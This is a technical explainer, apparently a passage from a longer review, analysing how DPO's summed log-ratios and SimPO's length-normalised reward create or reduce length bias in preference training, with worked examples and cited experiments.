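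$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) = \beta\Bigg[\underbrace{\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2}\,(\delta_w-\delta_l)}_{\text{per-token term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\delta_w+\delta_l}{2}\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)}_{\text{length term}}\Bigg].$$

This decomposition does not come from any of the papers cited here, but multiplying out the brackets confirms it.

The per-token term is positive when training has raised the average log-probability of the chosen response's tokens more than that of the rejected response's tokens, which is the goal of preference training. The length term is the average of the two mean log-ratios multiplied by the difference in length, so it can be large even when $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ are equal, meaning that training has favoured neither response per token.

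Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected response has 200, and β = 0.1. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. If an update raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.01, the chosen response's log-ratio becomes 4 and the rejected response's becomes 2, so the reward gap is 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.598. The policy is no better at distinguishing the two responses, since every token's log-probability rose equally. If the lengths are swapped, the same update produces a gap of −0.2 and the loss rises to 0.798.

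Whether this shortcut lowers the average loss therefore depends on the labels. If the longer response is chosen in half the pairs, the average loss after the update is 0.698, slightly worse than the initial 0.693. The average falls below 0.693 when the longer response is chosen in more than about 52.5% of pairs. Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, at 56% to 63%, all exceed that threshold. A mild skew in the labels thus lets DPO reduce its loss without learning to distinguish better responses from worse ones. Averaging the log-ratio over tokens would remove this shortcut, because raising every token's log-ratio by the same amount leaves the difference between two averages unchanged.

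A policy's probabilities over all possible responses must add up to one, so it can make both responses in every pair more likely only by taking probability from text outside the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning does this, so it is possible, but a model that has already trained on similar text has less probability left to take.

### What happens when the log-ratios fall

The length term changes sign when the average of $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ is negative. This can happen because DPO lowers the likelihoods of both responses, making both means negative. It also happens if the chosen response becomes more probable but the rejected response's log-probability falls by more per token than the chosen one's rises. Raheja and Pochhi describe this pattern in DPO training.

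For some datasets the negative sign is to be expected. Many developers sample both responses from the SFT model, which then also serves as the reference model. Averaged over fresh responses from the reference model, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

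Any change to the policy makes the reference model's own responses less probable on average, measured in logs. DPO can still raise the chosen ones, but it has to lower the others by at least as much. (A policy that memorises its training pairs can escape this, because the identity concerns fresh samples.)

A negative length term makes the implicit reward underrate long chosen responses. The gradient weight is larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly, so the term can encourage verbosity by giving more weight to pairs with long chosen responses. The table compares the 400-token and 200-token responses in four cases where both have the same mean log-ratio, so any difference in their rewards comes from length.

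| Mean log-ratio of both responses | Longer response | Reward gap | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | Chosen | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| +0.01 | Rejected | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.55 |
| −0.05 | Chosen | −1.0 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| −0.05 | Rejected | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

When log-ratios have risen, pairs with a longer rejected response carry slightly more weight. When they have fallen by 0.05 per token, pairs with a longer chosen response carry almost three times as much weight as the others. Training is then driven mainly by pairs that push the model to make a long response more probable, while pairs that should teach it to prefer a short one have little effect.

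The effect persists even when the policy has learned to distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. Suppose $\delta_w$ = 0.01 and $\delta_l$ = −0.03. The per-token term contributes 1.2 to the gap whichever response is longer. The length term subtracts 0.2 if the chosen response is longer, giving a gap of 1.0, and adds 0.2 if it is shorter, giving a gap of 1.4. The pair with the longer chosen response therefore gets about 36% more weight, even though the policy separates the responses equally well per token in both pairs.

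The reward favours longer chosen responses only while log-ratios are rising on average. Once log-ratios fall, the reward is biased against longer chosen responses, but the updates are biased towards them. Claims in the literature that DPO "overestimates" long chosen responses refer to the first case.

With balanced labels, the weights also tend to bring the average log-ratio back towards zero. After a general fall, they increase for pairs with a longer chosen response, where more tokens are pushed up than down. After a general rise, they increase for pairs with a longer rejected response. The correction after a fall may lengthen the model's answers because it raises the probability of long chosen responses.

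### Long responses supply more of the gradient

The gradient depends on length in a second way, which is present from the very first step. DPO multiplies the gradients of both responses' log-probabilities by the same coefficient, β times the weight, and each of those gradients is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

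In the example pair, the update sums 400 token gradients that push the chosen response's probability up and 200 that push the rejected response's down, each multiplied by 0.05 at the start of training. Every token has the same weight, so the longer response has more influence. The difference depends on how closely the token gradients within each response align. If they all point the same way, the 400-token sum is twice as large as the 200-token sum, but if they point in unrelated directions, it is only about 1.4 times as large.

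A pair with responses of 400 and 200 tokens supplies as many token gradients as ten pairs with responses of 40 and 20 tokens, so the long pairs in a batch also have a disproportionate influence on what the model learns.

This probably leads to longer answers through the end-of-text token, which stops generation. Making an ordinary token more likely at any position takes probability from the alternatives, including the end-of-text token. A 400-token chosen response therefore trains the policy to continue at hundreds of positions and to stop at one, and half of those positions come after the point where the rejected response ended. When the rejected response is longer, the update instead discourages continuing. This explanation is an inference from the form of the loss, and confirming it would require measuring the end-of-text token's probability at each position during training.

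Even in a balanced dataset, the two kinds of pair may not cancel out, because raising and lowering a response's probability may not have equal and opposite effects. Making one long response more probable also tends to make similar long responses more probable. When a long response becomes less probable, the probability it loses has to go elsewhere, and much of it may go to other long text. Liu and colleagues make the related argument that when DPO suppresses a long rejected response, the short chosen one does not necessarily gain.

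Their mathematical case for the gradient argument is weaker. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves and compare the sizes of the derivatives:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| \Bigg/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}.$$

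A longer response usually has a much lower probability, so the ratio is large when the chosen response is longer. If every token had a log-probability of −1, the ratio for the 400/200 pair would be $e^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{86}$. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO concentrates on making the chosen response more likely when it is the longer one, and on suppressing the rejected response when that one is longer.

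Nothing in training is that lopsided. An optimiser changes the model's parameters, and a given change in the parameters moves a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount. Differentiating with respect to the log-probabilities removes this effect of scale:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}.$$

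The two derivatives are equal in size and opposite in sign, whatever the lengths. The enormous ratio cancels, leaving only the number of token gradients in each sum. For this pair, that number makes a difference of a factor between 1.4 and 2.

### Training only on longer or only on shorter chosen responses

To test the dependence on length, Lu and colleagues took 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in which the chosen response was longer than the rejected one, and another 27,000 in which it was shorter. They fine-tuned Tulu 2 13B, an open SFT model, on each subset and on the full dataset of 61,000 pairs. They repeated each run with SamPO, their variant of DPO, which randomly samples the same number of tokens from both responses before summing the log-ratios.

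The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions), and the average accuracy across these two and three other tests, which cover physical common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness.

| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model only | 40.6 | 37.2 | 49.7 |
| DPO, chosen always longer | 41.2 | 37.9 | 51.0 |
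| DPO, chosen always shorter | 34.5 | 6.0 | 40.6 |
| DPO, full dataset | 42.6 | 43.8 | 52.0 |
| SamPO, chosen always longer | 42.6 | 38.0 | 50.8 |
| SamPO, chosen always shorter | 41.7 | 33.9 | 49.7 |
| SamPO, full dataset | 42.7 | 44.1 | 52.8 |

DPO performed well with the longer chosen responses but collapsed with the shorter ones, where IFEval accuracy dropped from 37% to 6%. Lu and colleagues also tracked the implicit reward gap on a common test set during training. The gap changed in much the same way with longer chosen responses as with the full dataset, but DPO badly underestimated the reward when trained with shorter ones.

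They attribute this to the number of token log-ratios summed for each response. A much longer chosen response accumulates more of them, so DPO overestimates its reward and it contributes more to the update. DPO underestimates the reward of a good but short chosen response, which then contributes too little. They call each response's summed log-ratio a "sequence-level KL divergence", hence the paper's title. A longer response does contribute more token gradients to the update, but they are wrong about the weight on those gradients, which shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards grows.

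The length term suggests a more specific reason for the collapse. If the chosen response is always shorter, the loss falls whenever the average log-ratio falls, regardless of what the responses contain. DPO can therefore lower the loss by making all of its text less probable, including good answers. If the chosen response is always longer, DPO can instead make all the text more probable, which resembles extra supervised fine-tuning and does little damage. SamPO prevents both shortcuts by comparing equal numbers of tokens, so a uniform rise or fall in the log-ratio cancels out and doesn't change the loss.

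Comparing the two subsets does not isolate the effect of length, because pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer probably differ in other ways too. For example, the longer answer may have been padded or wrong. Comparing DPO with SamPO on the same subset gives better evidence, since the data are identical and only the reward changes. SamPO scored nine points higher on average in that comparison, but its average of 49.7 was the same as the SFT model's. Removing the length term therefore prevented the damage without teaching the model much that these tests measure.

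The experiment shows that the length term can seriously harm benchmark accuracy, but it doesn't show how much longer the term makes the answers.

### Turning down the extra tokens

LD-DPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, multiplies the log-probability of every token beyond the length of the shorter response in a pair by a constant α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens.

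With Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, answers became clearly shorter as α went from 1 to 0.5 and changed little below that. Liu and colleagues also applied the reduction to only one side of the pair at a time:

| Where the extra tokens count for less | Average AlpacaEval 2 answer (tokens) | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 326 | 38.3% |
| Nowhere (ordinary DPO) | 393 | 40.2% |
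| Chosen responses only | 352 | 43.4% |
| Rejected responses only | 351 | 42.2% |
| Both | 308 | 44.0% |

The two partial changes shortened answers by almost the same amount, 41 and 42 tokens, and together they shortened them by 85. The result for rejected responses is surprising at first, because DPO trains the model to make the extra tokens of a long rejected response less likely, and one would expect a weaker push against long text to produce longer answers.

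The gradient weights may explain this result. If log-ratios have fallen on average, the extra tokens in a long rejected response widen the reward gap, so DPO gives the pair less weight, as if the policy had already learned it. Reducing those tokens' contribution shrinks the gap, so the pair keeps its weight and training continues to favour the short chosen response. Liu and colleagues suggest less formally that the change redirects training towards the shorter chosen response. The result also counts against their statement that the push towards long chosen responses is the main cause of verbosity, since pairs with long rejected responses mattered just as much. However, the result comes from a single model, and they do not report how much answer lengths vary between repeated runs.

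Other parts of their analysis are less informative about DPO. They plot the difference $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ during training and find that it is negative when the chosen response is longer and positive when the rejected response is longer. They take this difference to reflect the implicit reward, but it leaves out the reference model. An untrained model would also show much the same pattern, because a longer response nearly always has a lower summed log-probability.

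Liu and colleagues also compare how much this difference changes when they ignore the extra tokens. For Llama 2 13B Chat, it rises by 19.7 on pairs with a longer chosen response and falls by 14.0 on the others. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it rises by 18.4 and falls by 13.7. They infer that Llama 2 is more sensitive to length during DPO. But these changes measure how improbable the extra text is under each policy, so Llama 3's may be smaller because a stronger model predicts text better.

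They support the same inference with the best α for each chat model, which was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B. This ordering fits their view that more capable models need less correction, but with three models from different families, the ordering could easily have another cause.

It is still unclear how much of DPO's extra length comes from summing the log-ratios over tokens. In Lu and colleagues' runs with Tulu 2 13B on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the average AlpacaEval 2 answer from 262 to 372 tokens. Sampling equal numbers of tokens from the chosen and rejected responses removed 30% of that increase, while averaging the log-ratios removed 81%.

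### Does the reference model already cancel length?

A long response has a low probability under both the policy and the reference model. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, so the effect of length could plausibly cancel. At the start of training it cancels exactly, because every log-ratio is zero, so every pair has a reward gap of zero and the same weight, regardless of how long its responses are.

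The cancellation removes only what the policy and the reference model have in common. Once training changes the policy, each token has its own small log-ratio, and the reward sums them. Even at the start of training, when all rewards are zero, a longer response contributes more token gradients.

The reference model still removes most of the problem. Without it, the reward would be β times the summed log-probability. If β = 0.1 and every token has a log-probability of −1, the 400-token response scores −40 and the 200-token response scores −20. If the longer response is the chosen one, the reward gap is −20, compared with −1 in the worst case in the table of gradient weights above.

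*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook (Roitman, 2026), says DPO's summed loss can favour shorter responses and implicitly penalises verbosity. This seems to contradict the discussion so far. As a description of the score, it is true of summed log-probabilities with no reference model, and of DPO's reward when log-ratios have fallen on average.

Training on such a score can still produce longer answers. When the chosen response is longer and the gap is −20, the pair's weight in the gradient is practically 1. When the chosen response is shorter and the gap is +20, the weight is about two billionths. The model would therefore learn almost exclusively from pairs in which the chosen response is longer, and it could rank them correctly only by making long responses far more probable than they were. Meng and colleagues describe this as artificially inflating the probabilities of longer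 sequences, and when they removed length normalisation from SimPO's reward, the model wrote longer and worse answers.

Much of the apparent disagreement about the direction of the bias comes from this difference between a score and the model trained on it. A score that penalises long responses can still train a model to write them, because training has to overcome the penalty whenever the longer response is labelled as better. DPO has the same problem in a milder form, and only when log-ratios are falling.

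### Text that the policy writes itself

The preference data cover only a small part of what a policy might write, and the implicit reward behaves differently on the rest. The average log-ratio is zero or negative on responses drawn from the reference model, but zero or positive on the policy's own. The length term can therefore lower the reward for long responses in the training data and raise it for long responses the policy writes itself. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' test, in which the reward clearly tracked length only on the policies' own answers.

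The effect also occurs without DPO. *LaSeR* (2025) calculated the log-ratio between the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and the base model Qwen2.5-7B for 32 solutions that the reasoning model wrote to one competition mathematics problem. In all 32, the running total rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. Wrong solutions to such problems are generally longer than right ones, so the summed log-ratio is a poor indicator of correctness. One problem is a small sample, but the trend matches what the mathematics predicts.

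During ordinary DPO training, the policy generates no text, so this bias cannot act on it directly. The bias matters when developers use the implicit reward to rank new answers, as Chen and colleagues did. A test on preference data alone may therefore miss a length bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call the general problem a gap between measurement and optimisation. Researchers check a correction on a fixed dataset, but its effects appear in the text the corrected policy later writes. They prove that no score computed on the fixed dataset can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts the pressure onto a related feature.

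Their main experiment used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, although they extend the theory to DPO. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a deduction from the reward for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared in the run without the deduction.

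## How does SimPO score a response without a reference model?

SimPO's implicit reward is a response's average log-likelihood under the policy, $a(x,y)$, multiplied by β:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \beta\, a(x,y), \qquad a(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

The three-token response "bright blue." had an average log-probability of −0.61, so with β = 2 its reward is −1.22. The reward is never positive, and it approaches zero as the policy finds each token more predictable. As in DPO, the gap between two rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry model, but SimPO first subtracts the target margin γ. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the averages for the chosen and rejected responses:

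$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big).$$

Meng and colleagues set β to 2.0 or 2.5 in their main experiments, far above DPO's usual 0.1, because SimPO's β multiplies an average log-probability per token rather than a sum over hundreds of tokens. With β = 2 and no margin, a predicted preference of 0.90 requires the two responses' averages to differ by 1.1. The chosen response's tokens are then typically three times as probable as the rejected response's.

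### Why dropping the reference model is not enough

Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.00, and the rejected response has 200 tokens with an average of −1.10. The policy already assigns the chosen response a slightly higher probability per token, but a reward based on summed log-probabilities would score it much lower, at −400 versus −220.

For the two sums to be equal, the chosen response's average would have to rise from −1.00 to −0.55 while the rejected response's stayed the same. That is a gain of 0.45 per token, which raises a typical token's probability from 0.37 to 0.58. The policy can also close the gap by raising the log probability of every token equally in both responses. A gain of 0.9 per token brings the averages to −0.10 and −0.20 and both sums to −40. A typical token in the chosen response then has a probability of 0.90, and text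 that predictable is likely to be repetitive. Meng and colleagues warn that inflating probabilities this way increases the risk of degenerate output.

DPO's reference model removes most of this handicap, while SimPO removes it by dividing each response's log-probability by its length. The chosen response then leads by 0.10 from the start, and adding the same amount to every token's log-probability doesn't change that lead.

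Dividing by length doesn't remove everything that the reference model would have subtracted. Some text is predictable whatever the prompt. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, separate the two influences with Bayes' rule:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(x \mid y) + \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_\theta(x).$$

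The first term on the right measures how well the response fits the prompt, and the second measures how common the response is in general. The third is the same for both responses. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" has a high second term and therefore a high average log-likelihood. In DPO, the reference model cancels most of this term as long as the policy still resembles it. SimPO has no reference model to cancel the term, so its reward partly measures how common the wording is.

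SimPO can also be described as DPO with a reference model that knows nothing. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, imagine a uniform reference that gives every token in a vocabulary of size $|V|$ the same probability, so that $\log U(y \mid x) = -|y|\log|V|$. With length normalisation, each response's reward becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{U(y \mid x)} = r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) + \beta\log|V|.$$

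The extra constant is the same for both responses and cancels, which leaves SimPO with a margin of zero. Wu and colleagues argue that the uniform reference also produces the margin γ, because $\beta(\log U(y_w \mid x) - \log U(y_l \mid x))$ is a constant. But by their own definition of $U$, that quantity equals $\beta(|y_l|-|y_w|)\log|V|$, which changes with the lengths of the responses. To treat it as constant, they assume that chosen and rejected responses come from separate parts of the vocabulary, which isn't true of ordinary text. The comparison with a uniform reference is therefore sound for the reward but doesn't explain the margin.

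### What one token contributes to the gradient

The gradient of the SimPO loss has the same structure as DPO's, with each response's gradient divided by its length:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\, s_\theta\,\big(\nabla_\theta a_w - \nabla_\theta a_l\big), \qquad \nabla_\theta a(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|},$$

$$s_\theta = \sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w) + \gamma\big).$$

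In SimPO, unlike in DPO, the token coefficients in each response add up to the same total, so a token in a short response has more weight than a token in a long one. With β = 2, before multiplying by $s_\theta$, each token's coefficient is 0.005 in the 400-token response and 0.01 in the 200-token response. It would be 0.1 in a 20-token response.

Averaging over tokens removes the advantage that long responses have in DPO and may reverse it. For a 200-token and a 400-token response, the averaged gradients are equally large if the token gradients within each response all point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, averaging cancels more of them in the longer response, and the 200-token gradient is about 1.4 times as large as the 400-token one. Averaging also stops pairs of long responses from outweighing pairs of short ones in a batch.

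Averaging is a disadvantage when only a few tokens determine which response is better. If a 1,000-token solution fails because of one wrong number, the token containing the error gets a thousandth of the response's weight, compared with a twentieth in a 20-token answer. DPO applies the same coefficient to that token in both cases.

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, but SimPO's weight $s_\theta$ already depends on the probabilities the SFT model assigns to the two responses. With β = 2 and no margin, the example pair starts at 0.45, and it would start at 0.55 if the labels were swapped. With β = 10, which Meng and colleagues used in a later Llama 3 run, those weights are 0.27 and 0.73. SimPO therefore gives more weight, from the first step, to pairs where the rejected response is more probable per token under the SFT model.

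### Removing length normalisation

Meng and colleagues removed only the division by length from SimPO to measure its effect. They tested this with Mistral 7B, an open model from Mistral AI, in two settings. In the Base setting, they fine-tuned the raw model on UltraChat, a public set of dialogues, then trained it on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. In the Instruct setting, they started from Mistral's chat model and sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. A small reward model, PairRM, scored the answers, and the best and worst became the preference pair.

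| Setting | Length normalisation | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average AlpacaEval 2 answer (characters) | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | 21.5% | 20.8% | 1,868 | 16.6% |
| Base | No | 11.9% | 13.2% | 2,345 | 9.4% |
| Instruct | Yes | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 | 21.0% |
| Instruct | No | 19.1% | 19.7% | 2,067 | 16.3% |

The losses of 9.6 and 13.0 points in LC win rate are large compared with the standard deviation of a win rate in these experiments, which is about 1 point, though that figure doesn't include variation between training runs. Without normalisation, SimPO also had lower LC win rates than DPO, which scored 15.1% and 26.8%.

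Meng and colleagues explain that the unnormalised model writes long, repetitive text, and that normalisation shortens answers by up to 25% in most cases. In the Base setting, removing normalisation lengthened AlpacaEval answers by 26%. In the Instruct setting, it shortened them by 6%, from 2,193 to 2,067 characters, but the LC win rate fell more than in the Base setting, so verbosity cannot explain that loss. On Arena-Hard, removing normalisation lengthened the same Instruct model's answers by 26%, so the effect on length depends on the prompts as well as the training.

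The data may explain part of the difference between the settings. According to Meng and colleagues, chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths in the Instruct data, which makes training less likely to favor long responses. That doesn't explain why the answers became worse.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on SimPO's own training data and found much smaller effects. The third row of the table uses preference labels from a stronger reward model, ArmoRM.

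| Model | LC win rate: with / without normalisation | Raw win rate: with / without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 30.2 / 30.5 | 32.1 / 38.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.8 / 42.4 | 38.0 / 40.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, stronger labels | 55.6 / 49.2 | 49.6 / 52.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 72.4 / 71.2 | 65.0 / 69.9 |

For Mistral 7B Instruct, the 13-point loss disappeared. Removing normalisation raised the raw win rate for all four models, while the LC win rate fell for three and barely changed for the fourth. This pattern would fit unnormalised models writing longer answers of similar or slightly lower quality, but the comparison doesn't include answer lengths. The runs also show that a policy can train successfully on summed log-probabilities without a reference model, since the unnormalised version beat DPO by ten points on Mistral.

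A badly scaled β could explain the disagreement. The summed log-probabilities of the example pair differ by 180. With β = 0.1, the reward gap is 18, but with β = 2.5, which suits averaged log-probabilities, it is 450. At that scale, nearly every pair whose responses differ much in length gets a gradient weight of almost exactly 0 or 1. Both papers list the β values tried for SimPO, but neither gives a separate list for the unnormalised runs. If Meng and colleagues kept the original β, their ablation measured the effect of a badly scaled β as well as the effect of removing normalisation.

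Liao and colleagues' comparison of SimPO with and without length normalisation probably combines two earlier experiments rather than adding a third. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, in both Base and Instruct versions, and report results without normalisation for the two Instruct models. Without it, SimPO's LC win rate falls from 32.1% to 30.5% on Mistral and from 44.7% to 42.4% on Llama 3. But the SimPO scores with normalisation are identical to Meng and colleagues', and those without it are identical to Wu and colleagues'. DPO's scores also suggest that the results come from different experiments, because DPO has no length normalisation to remove, yet its LC win rate on Mistral is 26.8% in the main results and 20.3% in the ablation.

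Their results for their own method, RMiPO, are more useful. RMiPO is SimPO with a margin that varies from pair to pair. Without length normalisation, its LC win rate fell from 38.1% to 33.7% on Mistral and from 49.1% to 44.4% on Llama 3. Dividing by length therefore seems to improve LC win rates in most settings, more often by a few points than by ten.

### Does the trained policy still favour long text?

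Meng and colleagues also calculated the Spearman correlation between response length and the average log-likelihood that the trained policies assign to held-out responses, which the policies did not generate. This correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if a longer response always has a higher average and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Training | Correlation between length and average log-likelihood |
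|---|---|
| SimPO without length normalisation | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.59 |
| SimPO | 0.34 |

The unnormalised loss made long responses much more probable per token, as expected, because it puts them at a disadvantage. DPO had the same effect to a lesser degree, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the reference model implicitly normalising for length.

SimPO's correlation of 0.34 is close to the SFT model's. Some positive correlation is probably normal, because later tokens in a long text are often easier to predict when the model has more context. On this evidence, SimPO adds little length bias beyond the SFT model's.

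When the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, the model trained without length normalisation gave it a lower average log-likelihood. This fits the tiny gradient weight that summed log-probabilities give to pairs with a short chosen response. SimPO gave the chosen response the higher average at every length difference, always by a larger margin than the SFT model.

Peng and colleagues credit SimPO's reward with "effectively mitigating length bias". This is a fair description of the scores, but it doesn't mean that the policy writes shorter answers. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, despite DPO's stronger correlation with length.

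### Does the reward match how the model generates text?

Meng and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the reference model: efficiency and a mismatch between training and generation. DPO trains a log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, but generation uses only the policy. They argue that generation is guided approximately by the average log-likelihood, which SimPO trains directly.

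In the SimPO paper's analysis of UltraFeedback training pairs, almost half of the pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly after training had a lower average log-likelihood for the chosen response than for the rejected one. SimPO's reward always ranks responses in the same order as their average log-likelihood, because the reward is that average times a constant.

DPO's result is unsurprising, since its loss depends only on changes in likelihood relative to the reference model. The mismatch matters only if the average log-likelihood determines what the model writes.

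In ordinary sampling, the model draws one token at a time, so its probability of producing a particular response depends on the summed log-probability, not the average. In the example pair, average log-likelihood ranks the 400-token response higher, but the policy is $e^{180}$ (about $10^{78}$) times as likely to produce the exact 200-token response.

Beam search fits the argument better because it extends several partial responses at once and keeps the ones with the best scores. Developers often divide those scores by length so that short responses don't have an automatic advantage. Meng and colleagues cite this practice, along with the scoring of multiple-choice answers, but their own evaluations didn't use beam search. They sampled AlpacaEval answers at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9, where a lower temperature favours probable tokens more strongly. For Arena-Hard, they used greedy decoding,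 which takes the most probable token at each step and, like sampling, doesn't calculate an average over the response.

The average log-probability is still informative about generation because it measures how likely the policy is to choose a response's tokens at a typical step. Raising it makes the policy more likely to choose similar tokens in similar places, even though any exact 400-token response remains extremely improbable. The sum is a poor substitute in practice because it mostly reflects length when responses differ a lot in length. The average is therefore a sensible way to compare responses of different lengths, but the claim that it matches generation is too strong. SimPO's reward resembles generation mainly because neither uses a reference model.

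Meng and colleagues also found that SimPO's reward agreed with the preference labels on held-out pairs more often than DPO's did. This is better evidence for the reward than the training-pair comparison, because it tests each method's reward against the labels without assuming that average log-likelihood is the right standard.

### Earlier losses without a reference model

SimPO was not the first preference loss to use only the policy's probabilities. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues proposed RRHF in 2023, and two others followed in 2024: Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), from Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, which did well in machine translation, and ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne. In the notation used for SimPO's loss, the chosen response's summed log-probability is $|y_w|\,a_w$. For a single pair, the losses are

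$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} &= \max(0,\, a_l - a_w) - \lambda\,|y_w|\,a_w, \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} &= -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,|y_w|\,a_w - \beta\,|y_l|\,a_l\big) - \lambda\,|y_w|\,a_w, \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} &= -a_w - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{e^{a_w}}{1-e^{a_w}} - \log \frac{e^{a_l}}{1-e^{a_l}}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

Each loss has a part that compares the two responses and a supervised part that raises the probability of the chosen response. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The table shows the comparison part, without λ, for the example pair, where $a_w$ is −1.00 and $a_l$ is −1.10.

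| Loss | What it compares | Comparison loss for the example pair | Supervised part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average log-likelihoods | 0 | Yes |
| CPO, β = 0.1 | Summed log-probabilities | 18.0 | Yes |
| ORPO | Log-odds of the average token probability | 0.62 | Yes |
| SimPO, β = 2, no margin | Average log-likelihoods | 0.60 | No |

RRHF uses essentially the same score as SimPO, but its comparison loss drops to zero as soon as the chosen response has the higher average log-probability per token, whereas SimPO's loss keeps widening the gap. CPO sums the log-probabilities instead, which puts long chosen responses at a disadvantage, and its loss for this pair is very large. SimPO without length normalisation or a margin would be CPO without its supervised loss term.

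RRHF used length normalisation the year before ORPO, although *AlphaPO* (2025) credits ORPO with introducing it. SimPO's contribution was to combine the average log-probability with DPO's logistic loss and a margin, and to leave out the supervised loss.

That combination mattered in Meng and colleagues' tests. RRHF's LC win rates on Mistral were 11.6% in the Base setting and 25.3% in the Instruct setting, 10 and 7 points below SimPO's. Averaging the log-likelihood therefore can't by itself explain SimPO's results. The supervised part may lower the other losses' scores on this benchmark. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised part to SimPO in a Llama 3 run, the LC win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, although accuracy on school mathematics improved.

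Comparing SimPO with CPO gives further evidence of how summing affects length. CPO's AlpacaEval answers were 19% to 48% longer than SimPO's in three of four settings and 2% shorter in the fourth. This evidence is weaker than the ablation because the two losses differ in more than normalisation.

### How much computation SimPO saves

SimPO needs only two of the four log-probabilities that DPO computes for each pair. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than an ordinary DPO implementation.

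The savings are modest because the reference model needs less computation and memory than the policy. It needs only a forward pass, which calculates probabilities. The policy also needs a backward pass, which calculates gradients and usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. By that rule of thumb, the reference model accounts for about a quarter of DPO's computation. Because it is frozen, it also needs no memory for gradients or the optimiser's running statistics, which take up far more space than the weights.

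Liao and colleagues report a similar saving in time and a larger one in memory. On four A800 GPUs, SimPO took 6.2 hours and DPO took nearly 8. Peak memory use was about 62% of capacity for SimPO and 82% for DPO.

Much of SimPO's memory advantage disappears if a developer computes DPO's reference log-probabilities in advance and removes the reference model from the GPUs. This requires storing only two numbers per pair, or about 120,000 for UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it ran the reference model's forward passes separately, but say that this was not standard practice in 2024.

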